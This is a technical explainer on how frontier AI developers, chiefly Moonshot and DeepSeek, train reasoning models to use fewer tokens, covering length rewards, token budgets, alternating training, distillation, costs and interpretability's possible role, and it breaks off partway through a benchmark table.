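# What frontier AI developers disclose about making reasoning models use fewer tokens, and whether interpretability played a part

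## What token efficiency means and how developers report it

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate working before its answer. This working, called the chain of thought, is made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a hard problem can take tens of thousands of them. A model is more token-efficient when it needs fewer output tokens to reach the same quality of result. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Qwen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published something about improving token efficiency, ranging from full training recipes to just a percentage. It is harder to find out whether interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, played any part in the improvement.

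### How a chain of thought arises and why it grows

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the previous ones, so every later step can use the intermediate results the model has written down. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) explains that "reasoning" means only that the model writes a step-by-step trace before its final response, and cautions against taking the word literally.

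DeepSeek explained how to train such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first version, R1-Zero, its researchers took an ordinary language model, gave it a template with one pair of tags for the working and another for the answer, and had it write 16 responses to each question. A program scored every response for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format, with equal weight. No part of the reward depended on what the working contained or how long it ran. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then turned each score into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of its group:

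advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its responses grew steadily longer. Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

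DeepSeek attributes the growth to the model learning to reflect and to explore alternatives. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes it more critically, as a habit of trying out branches, revising steps and self-correcting that develops when training mainly rewards the final answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced some of the growth to GRPO, which divides each response's training signal by the response's length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage of −1, each token is penalized by 1/1,000 in a 1,000-token answer but only 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token answer. Because training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, wrong answers get longer. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by standard deviation, which stopped that growth without hurting accuracy.

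Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute the details of that derivation, since a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as to the divisor, but they find a bias in the same direction using a different argument. For PPO, an older algorithm, they show that under common settings the average loss is roughly proportional to −R/T, where T is the response's length and R is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. When R is negative, the loss shrinks as T grows, so minimising it pushes length up, and when R is positive, minimising it pushes length down. To test this, they trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt earned the same reward of −0.5, but the responses still lengthened as the loss fell. They also report that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, one small reasoning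 model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes.

Responses commonly grow longer during training, but a developer can avoid this. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained one model twice, changing only the loss function. GRPO lengthened the model's responses, while GSPO, a variant that weighs whole responses instead of single tokens, shortened them. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data reversed the shortening under GSPO.

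*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) examines how response length affects accuracy in families of small models. Many were trained with a length penalty, a term in the reward that lowers the score of longer responses. As the strength of the penalty varied, accuracy mostly rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. One model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 at about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without the penalty. However, when the most frequent of many answers to each problem was used, longer reasoning kept improving accuracy, even where single answers had stopped improving. A developer who cuts length may therefore lose no accuracy on a one-attempt benchmark but still reduce it for users who run many attempts and take a vote.

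### What length costs

Providers charge by the token, including the tokens a model uses to reason. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens as output and Google reports them separately, but both bill them at the output rate, according to *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026). The price of a request is the number of input tokens times the input rate, plus the number of output tokens times the output rate. For reasoning models, the chain of thought usually makes up most of that price.

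Token use affects cost so much that list prices can mislead. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of 252 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered one AIME problem correctly, but GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens and Gemini used 12,335. Gemini's answer cost about two and a half times as much, even though Google charged $3 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $14. When the researchers set the price of thinking tokens to zero, the average number of these reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8. Thinking token use also varied by up to 9.7 times when the same model answered the same question again, which is a reason to distrust efficiency figures based on only a few runs.

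Longer responses also take more time, because a model generates tokens one after another. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), a mathematics paper written with the help of chat subscriptions, roughly converts 230,676 seconds of displayed thinking into about 6.9 million tokens at 30 per second, worth about $1,246 at list price. At that speed, a response of 20,000 tokens takes about eleven minutes.

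### Three savings that announcements run together

A claim that a new model is "more efficient" can mean fewer tokens per task, less computation per token, or fewer steps and tool calls per task. Only the first is token efficiency, and none of the three necessarily lowers costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model uses 20,000 tokens on a task at $20 per million, and that its successor uses 8,000 at $50 per million. The first costs 20,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.40, and the second costs 8,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $0.40. The successor uses 60% fewer tokens, but the user pays the same. They may wait less, since at 30 tokens per second the task would take about four and a half minutes instead of eleven. The user can't tell from the bill whether the successor does more computation per token, in place of reasoning it would otherwise have written out, or whether the developer has raised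 its profit margin.

Using fewer tokens can partly offset a higher price per token. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark modelled on a cooking video game, lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 5 at $25, with input prices also two to one. Yet an episode with Astra cost only 17% to 72% more, depending on the test condition. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found the reverse in an earlier generation of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, which sometimes cancelled out their lower price per token.

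Computation per token depends on the architecture, since a sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) compares sparse Qwen models, which have 35 billion parameters but use about 3 billion per token, with dense ones that use all 27.8 billion. Generating a thousand tokens with the dense model therefore takes several times as much computation as with the sparse one. According to the same paper, spending doesn't measure computation either, because it combines input and output usage with each provider's prices, and trace length measures only the recorded output. Recurrent depth, an architecture that passes each token through the same layers more than once, increases the computation per token and could in principle let a model write fewer tokens.

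The number of steps matters most for agents, which are models that call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter over many turns. The test set-up can create differences in step count between models. In *Switchcraft* (2026), Kimi K2.5 made a median of 2 calls per multi-turn task, compared with 21 for every other model. The test program required a tool call in each request, so the other models kept calling tools until they hit the step limit. Kimi's interface did not enforce this requirement, and Kimi ended its turns with a text reply.

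### Why interpretability enters the question

Interpretability research uses a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) to explain or change the model's behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether the model has already settled on an answer. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change behaviour, for instance to make the model re-check itself less. Black-box methods use only inputs, outputs and rewards. They include length penalties; distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs or output probabilities; and Moonshot's Toggle, which alternates training with and without a token budget (a limit on response length). Despite its name, "TokenProbe", from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng,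 Hua and colleagues, 2026), is also a black-box method, because it scores tokens by the probability the model assigned to them as it wrote and doesn't read activations.

Much of the money and talent in interpretability comes from people who want to make AI safer. If their findings also make models cheaper or more capable, that spillover bears on whether such work should be published and how to count its benefits. How worrying it is depends on the research's counterfactual contribution, the part of a gain that would have come later, or not at all, without the research. Reasoning length is a good test case because anyone with access to a model can count its tokens, and using fewer saves money. The Straits Times' *Goodbye to tokenmaxxing and hello to token efficiency* (2026) describes companies turning away from the idea that staff should use as many tokens as possible, now that the bills are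 large.

Interpretability could plausibly help too, since a method that looks inside the network might identify written reasoning that the model doesn't need. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks on which the written reasoning had little influence on the answer. On those tasks, training without any written reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training with it.

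But black-box methods alone have already cut token use substantially. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) gave zero reward to any response over a fixed length, fixed several faults in the training algorithm, and cut output by over 70% without losing accuracy. Because the responses were shorter, a model could also run several attempts in parallel and score higher in the same waiting time. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 models by 15% to 47.3% while average accuracy held or improved. Several of the larger models solved slightly fewer problems at least once in eight attempts, a drop of one or two problems out of thirty. Given these published results, a developer's announcement that its new model uses half the tokens is not, by itself, evidence that interpretability played a part.

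### What each kind of document normally contains

The evidence therefore has to come from what developers write and say about their methods. A document's disclosure rate is the probability that a developer would mention a method in it if they had used that method, and this rate differs between documents.

Technical reports give the most detail. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward formulas, the learning rate, the number of responses per question and the length limits. It also reports problems, such as a reward for sticking to one language that slightly lowered performance. System cards accompany releases and deal mainly with safety, including safeguards and tests for dangerous capabilities, deception and other misbehaviour. They usually describe training in a few general paragraphs. Launch posts promote the model with benchmark scores, prices and claims such as "the same result with so many per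 cent fewer tokens". These claims often omit the baseline or the settings behind the figure.

Developer documentation describes how to use a model, including its effort settings, which let users request more or less work. Outsiders can check some of this documentation. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, sent requests with no effort setting and confirmed that three GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium, as documented. Anthropic documents high as the default for Claude Fable 5, so comparing it with those models at default settings means comparing high effort with medium. The documented default for Claude Sonnet 5 is also high, yet calls that explicitly requested high cost about 15% more on average than calls that omitted the setting. This estimate is imprecise, and the explicit call always went first in the queue. The documentation describes the control users have but gives little information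 about the training that produced it.

Interviews are the least predictable source. A researcher may briefly explain why a team chose a method that no report mentions, but usually without giving numbers. Listeners also cannot always tell whether the researcher means a released model, an experiment or something the team hopes to do.

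## Moonshot's reports: length rewards, token budgets and alternating training

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published its methods for shortening reasoning since January 2025, and two of its technical reports include the reward formulas. The methods adjust the reward, select training examples or, in one case, average two models' weights. None of them requires any information about a response beyond its length and whether it is correct. Between reports, Moonshot changed how heavily length counts in training and when it stops counting.

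### The length reward in Kimi k1.5

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, refer to the growth of responses during reinforcement learning as overthinking. The longer responses scored better, but they made training as well as use more expensive, and people often didn't want them. The researchers therefore added a length reward to the reward for a correct answer. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, and a program computes for each response:

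length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Here "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group, so the value ranges from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives this value. A wrong response receives it only if it is negative and otherwise gets 0, so short wrong responses earn no bonus. The program multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward.

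In an invented example, a model gives eight responses to one problem. Six are correct, at 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 14,000 tokens, and two are wrong, at 12,000 and 24,000. The lengths span 20,000 tokens. The 4,000-token response gets a length reward of 0.5, the 8,000-token response gets 0.5 − 4,000/20,000 = 0.3, and the 14,000-token response gets 0. The 12,000-token response would get 0.1 but gets 0 because it is wrong, and the 24,000-token response gets −0.5. The length reward is multiplied by a weight and added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. With a weight of 1, the correct responses total between 1.0 and 1.5, and the wrong ones total 0 and −0.5. A correct response scores higher than a wrong one however long it is, and the same holds in any group if the weight is below 2.

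Because the formula compares responses only with each other, it keeps favoring shorter ones however short they all become. If all eight attempts shrank to a third of their length, their rewards would stay the same. The length of the longest response also affects the other rewards. If the 24,000-token failure had run to 44,000 tokens, the same 14,000-token correct response would have earned 0.25 instead of 0. Fatemi and colleagues' measurements showed that long failures are common enough for this to matter.

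In early experiments, Du and colleagues found that the length penalty slowed the first part of training. They therefore trained without it at first, then applied it at a constant strength for the rest of the run. A plausible reason for the slowdown is that when a model rarely solves a problem, its long attempts may be the only successful ones it can learn from.

### Four ways to make a long reasoner brief

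The same report compares four "long2short" methods. Each is meant to turn a model that reasons at length into one that gets most of the benefit in a short response.

- Model merging averages the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answering one. It requires no training.
- Shortest rejection sampling has the long-reasoning model answer each question eight times, and trains on the shortest correct response.
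- Preference training uses DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The better response is the shortest correct one. The worse ones are longer wrong responses, and also correct responses more than 1.5 times as long as the preferred one.
- Long2short reinforcement learning takes the model with the best balance of accuracy and length after ordinary training and trains it further, with the length reward and a much lower maximum length.

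Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the tokens used. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs, using a mean of 3,272 tokens. The model with the shortest answers scored 88.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using about as many tokens as other companies' short-answering models. Reinforcement learning required a second round of training, however, while merging models takes almost no compute.

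The long-reasoning version of k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, about 17 points more than the short model. Long2short therefore trades some accuracy for shorter responses, though the trade is favourable. Du and colleagues suggest alternating long2short with ordinary long-reasoning training to get the best performance out of a given length. A year later, Moonshot published a method that alternates in a similar way.

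### Budgets in Kimi K2

Moonshot set an absolute limit for an earlier model, Kimi K2, a 2025 model that answers without long reasoning. During reinforcement learning, each type of task had a maximum token budget, and the training program cut off and penalized any response that exceeded it. Moonshot reasoned that long responses can be worth the extra tokens on complex problems but often aren't on other tasks. It reported a significant gain in token efficiency but gave no figure.

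Unlike the k1.5 reward, a token ceiling doesn't favor shorter responses among those within the limit, so the pressure to shorten stops once the model's responses fit. But a budget set by task type gives easy and hard problems of the same type the same limit.

### Toggle

Moonshot then found a drawback to token budgets. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), models trained under rigid limits often failed to benefit when they were later allowed more tokens. On hard problems, they kept using the shortened reasoning they had learned. Moonshot calls this length-overfitting. A developer who wants to sell both cheap, quick answers and expensive, careful ones would lose some of the value of the careful answers.

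Toggle, Moonshot's answer, switches between two kinds of training every *m* iterations. If *m* were 10, the first ten iterations would apply a token budget, the next ten would not, and so on. In the budget phase, the reward for a response is:

adjusted reward = r × I[mean score < λ or length ≤ budget]

Here r is the ordinary reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score is the model's average over its attempts at that problem, and λ is a threshold. I equals 1 if either condition in the brackets holds, and 0 otherwise. So a correct response loses its reward only if it exceeds the token budget on a problem that the model already solves reliably. In the standard phase, the reward is r, and the model may write up to the usual maximum length.

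Each problem has its own token budget. At the start of training, Moonshot sets it to a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses to that problem, and the budget then stays fixed.

Suppose the eight attempts from earlier are the model's attempts at the start of training, the threshold is 0.5, and the chosen percentile is the median. The median length of the six correct attempts is midway between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, so the budget is 7,000. Six of the eight attempts are correct, so the mean score is 0.75, which is above the threshold, and the budget applies. The table also shows the k1.5 reward, with a weight of 1, for comparison.

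| Length (tokens) | Correct? | k1.5 reward | Toggle, budget phase | Toggle, standard phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | yes | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5,000 | yes | 1.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 6,000 | yes | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8,000 | yes | 1.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | yes | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 14,000 | yes | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12,000 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24,000 | no | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

K2.5's training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. In the standard phase the mean is 0.75, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. In the budget phase, assuming that Moonshot averages the adjusted rewards, the mean is 0.375. The three short correct responses then have an advantage of 0.625, and the other five have −0.375. Training therefore discourages each token of the correct 8,000-token response as strongly as each token of a wrong one. This is much harsher than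 k1.5's method, under which the same response scored above the group average.

Now suppose only three of the eight attempts are correct, at 8,000, 10,000 and 14,000 tokens, and the budget is still 7,000. The mean score is 0.375, below the threshold, so the budget doesn't apply and all three keep their reward. Without this exception, every attempt would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from having solved the problem. Toggle's threshold protects early learning on each problem for as long as that problem stays hard, while the k1.5 penalty did so by starting late for all problems at once.

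Because the budget is fixed, the pressure to shorten responses stops once all the model's correct responses to this problem fit within 7,000 tokens, since the two phases then give identical rewards. How short the final model's responses become therefore depends heavily on the percentile used to set the budget. If the budget were the shortest correct length, only the 4,000-token response would keep its reward, while if it were the longest, every correct response would.

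K2.5's algorithm also differs from GRPO in dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch, not by each response's own length. This avoids the bias towards long wrong answers that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in GRPO, so Toggle isn't there to correct it.

Raschka points out that both phases train the same model and that users of the finished model can't switch between them. K2.5's choice between a thinking mode and an instant mode is a separate feature, and Moonshot gives no separate training recipe for it. Raschka suggests that the model learned both formats from its example responses, some of which came from K2 and some from K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2.

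### What Toggle saved

Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking. Output fell by 25–30% on average and shrank on nearly all benchmarks, with little change in accuracy. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, responses also became shorter on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with a marginal loss of accuracy. The model had no budgets for those questions, so it seems to have learned to be brief more generally.

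Moonshot also reports that repeated verifications and mechanical calculations became much rarer in the chain of thought, though it gives no counts. The reward has no term for either habit, but removing the reward for over-long correct answers was enough to make the model re-check less. Interpretability researchers who use steering vectors also target re-checking.

Moonshot gives weaker evidence for its distinctive claim about Toggle, that alternating preserves the model's ability to use more tokens. It describes length-overfitting but doesn't measure it, and it reports Toggle's effect on K2 Thinking without comparing Toggle with a budget applied throughout training. A direct test would be to train one model each way, raise the token limit, and compare their gains on hard problems.

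The released K2.5 gives a mixed picture. Moonshot published these scores, in per cent, with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.5 (30k) | 96.1 (25k) | 93.1 (16k) | 95.0 (15k) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 89.4 (35k) | 95.4 (27k) | 92.5 (19k) | 97.3 (16k) |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 89.2 (32k) | 91.1 (24k) | 90.2 (18k) | 94.5 (15k) |
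| IMO-AnswerBench | 78.6 (37k) | 81.8 (36k) | 78.3 (27k) | 83.1 (18k) |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.6 (25k) | 85.0 (18k) | 83.3 (16k) | 87.4 (13k) |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.5 (13k) | 87.6 (14k) | 82.4 (7k) | 91.9 (8k) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 23.9 (29k) | 31.5 (24k) | 25.1 (21k) | 38.4 (13k) |

K2.5 was more accurate than K2 Thinking on all seven tests and used fewer tokens on six. The reduction ranged from 3% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, to 28% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On GPQA, K2.5 used slightly more tokens. The sum of the seven average token counts fell by about 16%, less than the reduction Toggle achieved by itself on K2 Thinking. But K2.5 also had further pre-training on text and images, new example responses and other reinforcement learning, any of which could have changed its response length, so the table doesn't isolate Toggle's effect.

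Gemini 3 Pro used about 42% fewer tokens than K2.5 on the same tests and scored higher on all but one. Developers split text into tokens differently, so the counts aren't exactly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Moonshot had made K2.5 less wordy than its predecessor, but it was still wordy compared with its competitors.

Moonshot doesn't give the accuracy threshold, the number of iterations in each phase or the percentile that sets the budget, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess them. It also doesn't explain how it sets a budget for a problem that has no correct responses at the start, and so no lengths from which to calculate a percentile.

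The same report also describes a 4.5-fold cut in waiting time, which comes from Agent Swarm rather than shorter reasoning. In Agent Swarm, K2.5 splits a task among copies that work in parallel. Moonshot limits the "critical steps", which are the main agent's steps plus those of the longest-running copy at each stage. If the main agent takes one step to launch three copies that take 10, 12 and 15 steps, the count is 16, though the system has taken 38 steps. The user waits less, but the total number of tokens may stay the same or rise.

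### From K2.6 to K3

Moonshot released three more models in the half-year after K2.5. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether models can identify who wrote a text, dates K2.6 to 20 April and K3 to 16 July. K2.7-Code, a programming model, was released on 12 June. AI Beat (2026) reports that K2.7-Code used roughly 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6 and scored 62.0 on Moonshot's own coding benchmark, up from 50.9. It kept K2.6's architecture, with 32 billion parameters active on each token, so the shorter reasoning probably came from training. We can't tell from the percentage whether that training was Toggle, a tighter budget or better examples.

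Moonshot changed its method more with K3. It held back the training details at launch and published a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), on 27 July. According to the abstract, Moonshot used reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort. Raschka writes that Moonshot first estimates a token budget for each problem. On a simple task with a checkable answer, a correct response then earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response over the budget gets −1. Other tasks use different rewards, including learned reward models and comparisons between pairs of responses.

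In K3, with the earlier 7,000-token budget, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens would score −1 and a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens would score 0. A long correct answer scored higher than any wrong one in k1.5, and the same as a wrong one in Toggle's budget phase. In K3 it scores lower than a wrong answer that stays within budget. Raschka's account includes no accuracy threshold or alternating phases.

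For Kimi K3, Moonshot trains separate models for separate token budgets. It starts with a maximum-effort model, which has a generous budget, then lowers the budget to produce high-effort and low-effort versions. It does this for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which makes nine specialists. It then combines them by on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes text and learns to match a specialist's token probabilities. Diogenes describes the same sequence in *Kimi K3: Research Notes*, as does Rots (2026) in *Kimi K3: a from-scratch implementation*. Rots's code has no working reinforcement-learning run, so it can't show how many tokens the method saves.

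Training separate specialists may also avoid length-overfitting. The maximum-effort specialist never trains under the tight budget, so it is less likely to lose the ability to use a long one. The final model could still mix up the effort levels, but an instruction in the prompt specifies which one to use.

K3's abstract also gives a 2.5-fold gain over K2 in "scaling efficiency", which is how much a model improves for a given amount of training computation. Moonshot likewise calls K2's optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, "token-efficient", meaning that the model learns more from each token of training text. Neither term describes how much the finished model writes. K3 needs more computation for each token it writes, because it uses 104 billion parameters per token, against 32 billion for K2. By that rough measure, K3 would have to write fewer than a third as many tokens as K2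 to use less computation on a task.

Users can now control length directly through an effort setting. K2.6 had no such setting, and K3 launched with only maximum effort, with lower levels to follow, according to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot AI's current documentation lists low, high and max, with max as the default. The same three levels apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as a further post-trained version of K3. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro's weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so outsiders with enough hardware can measure how many tokens each level saves.

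## DeepSeek's and Qwen's reports: length penalties, effort modes and distillation

DeepSeek released R1 in the same month as Kimi k1.5. It trained R1 without any reward for brevity, and R1's reasoning grew longer throughout training. By September 2026, DeepSeek had published a formula that applies a penalty for every reasoning token, and the size of the penalty depends on the effort level the user chooses. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, let users set a limit at which the reasoning is cut off.

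### R1 and the two releases after it

The supplement to DeepSeek's Nature article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports how many thinking tokens the finished model used. DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them at the first attempt, using 8,793 thinking tokens on average. It used fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and tended to use fewer than 100 for a sum like 1 + 1. DeepSeek counted the tokens that led to correct answers, so the difference isn't just due to long failed attempts.

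R1 had therefore learned to use somewhat fewer tokens on easier problems without being rewarded for it. DeepSeek suspects that the gap in token use between easy and hard problems would widen if training included an explicit token budget. Moonshot later did something similar by setting a budget for each problem.

Repeated short answers did not match the long reasoning. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, solved 24.7% of the same problems with 711 tokens on average. A majority vote over 16 of its answers barely raised its score, though it used more tokens in total than one R1 response.

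DeepSeek's choice of algorithm, GRPO, may have contributed to the growth in response length. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. PPO applies this penalty at every token, so longer responses build up a larger total, which DeepSeek thinks may hold length down. GRPO puts the drift term directly in the loss, which removes that possible limit on length. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model from time to time, so R1 could drift far from its starting point. In early experiments with two smaller models, however, responses grew longer and more repetitive without meaningfully improving accuracy on AIME.

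DeepSeek's next release, R1-0528, used even more tokens. In its May 2025 release note, DeepSeek reported that accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 70% to 87.5%. It also reported that the average response had grown from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question, and presented the extra length as deeper thinking.

Three months later, DeepSeek said that V3.1, after training to compress its chain of thought, used 20–50% fewer output tokens than R1-0528 with the same average performance. It didn't explain what that training was. The choice of baseline also makes the reduction look more impressive, because R1-0528 used nearly twice as many tokens as R1 on AIME. A 50% cut from R1-0528's 23,000 tokens would return token use to roughly R1's level, although with R1-0528's accuracy.

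### V3.2 and the cost of its length penalty

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is the first of these reports to mention a length penalty. DeepSeek trained specialist models for six domains, such as mathematics and agentic coding, and used their outputs as training examples for a single model. It then trained that model on all the task types together in one stage of reinforcement learning. For reasoning and agent tasks, the reward combined an outcome check, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language.

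DeepSeek gives neither a formula nor a weight for the penalty. In discussing the results, it attributes the limit on length to a "length constraint reward model", so it is unclear whether a simple rule or a trained model computed the penalty. DeepSeek does publish the GRPO objective, which still includes the division by length that Liu, Chen and colleagues blamed for lengthening wrong answers. V3.2's length penalty may therefore have partly offset a bias in the algorithm.

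DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty. The scores below are in per cent, apart from the Codeforces rating, with average output tokens in brackets:

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16k) | 96.0 (23k) | 44% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5 (19k) | 99.2 (27k) | 42% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2 (18k) | 94.4 (25k) | 39% |
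| IMO-AnswerBench | 78.3 (27k) | 84.5 (45k) | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 (16k) | 88.7 (27k) | 69% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 (7k) | 85.7 (16k) | 129% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1 (21k) | 30.6 (35k) | 67% |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2386 (42k) | 2701 (77k) | 83% |

Speciale scored higher on every test, by 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points on the first seven. This is the closest DeepSeek's reports come to testing how much a length penalty lowers scores, but DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added the dataset and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs. Those changes could explain some of the gain and some of the length.

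DeepSeek (2025) recommended V3.2 for daily use in its launch post and warned that Speciale needed more tokens. It was more candid in the technical report, which calls Speciale's token efficiency significantly inferior to Gemini 3 Pro's. The two models had almost the same rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but Speciale used 77,000 tokens per problem and Gemini used 22,000. DeepSeek says it imposed stricter token constraints on the official V3.2 to reduce cost and waiting time.

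Developers can report different token counts for the same model. Moonshot and DeepSeek both report a score of 94.5% on AIME 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking, but Moonshot puts average token use at 30,000 and DeepSeek at 24,000. On LiveCodeBench, Moonshot's figure is lower, at 25,000 compared with DeepSeek's 29,000. These differences are as large as some of the savings that developers announce, so a before-and-after comparison by one developer is more reliable than a comparison across two reports.

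A length penalty doesn't necessarily stop an agent from doing redundant work. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with one, but found that the model still often checked its work more than it needed to when using tools, which made some tasks exceed its 128,000-token limit.

Some of the wasted tokens came from R1's software rather than its reward. The software deleted the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new message arrived, so in a task with many tool calls, the model had to work through the problem again after each call. V3.2 keeps the reasoning until the user sends a new message, and V4 keeps it even then if the conversation involves tools. Keeping the reasoning avoids this repetition, but the provider has to store and process a longer history.

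### V4: a different penalty for each mode

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, which DeepSeek released as previews in April 2026. Each has three modes. In Non-think mode the model answers directly, in Think High it reasons first, and in Think Max it determines how long to reason, up to a much larger limit.

DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each domain by fine-tuning the base model on examples from that domain, then applying reinforcement learning with GRPO. To produce the different modes, it trains distinct specialists with different length penalties and context windows (the total amount of text a model can handle at once). Specialists with a heavier penalty and a smaller window learn to finish early, while the others have more room to explore.

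DeepSeek names these penalties but doesn't give their formula, their strength or the context windows used in training. When it tested the finished models on knowledge and reasoning, it used context windows of 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for Think High and 384,000 for Think Max.

Think Max also adds an instruction to the start of the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message. The model is told to use the greatest possible effort and take no shortcuts. It is also told to break the problem down, test its logic against edge cases and write out every step, including the alternatives it considered and the hypotheses it rejected. Its reasoning is therefore longer partly because it was trained differently for this mode and partly because it is told to write more.

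The specialists then have to become one model. V3.2 did this by training on the specialists' outputs and then running mixed reinforcement learning. V4 replaces the mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation, which minimizes:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the model in training (the student), π_Eᵢ is the *i*-th specialist (a teacher), and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. As with K3, the training program compares student and teacher at each token of the student's own text. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because an estimate based only on the token written, which needs fewer computing resources, made training unstable.

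This loss has no term for length, but it can still pass on a teacher's brevity, because ending the reasoning is itself a choice of token. Suppose that at some point in a solution the student gives a probability of 0.2 to the marker that closes its reasoning and 0.8 to carrying on, while the teacher gives 0.6 and 0.4. With only these two options, the divergence is:

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.4) ≈ 0.33

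The student can bring this to zero by being as likely to stop as the teacher is. It learns to reason at length from a teacher that does so in the same way, so the student's token use depends on which teachers DeepSeek chose and how it trained them.

The value of the extra reasoning varies greatly between tasks. These are V4-Pro's scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
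|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
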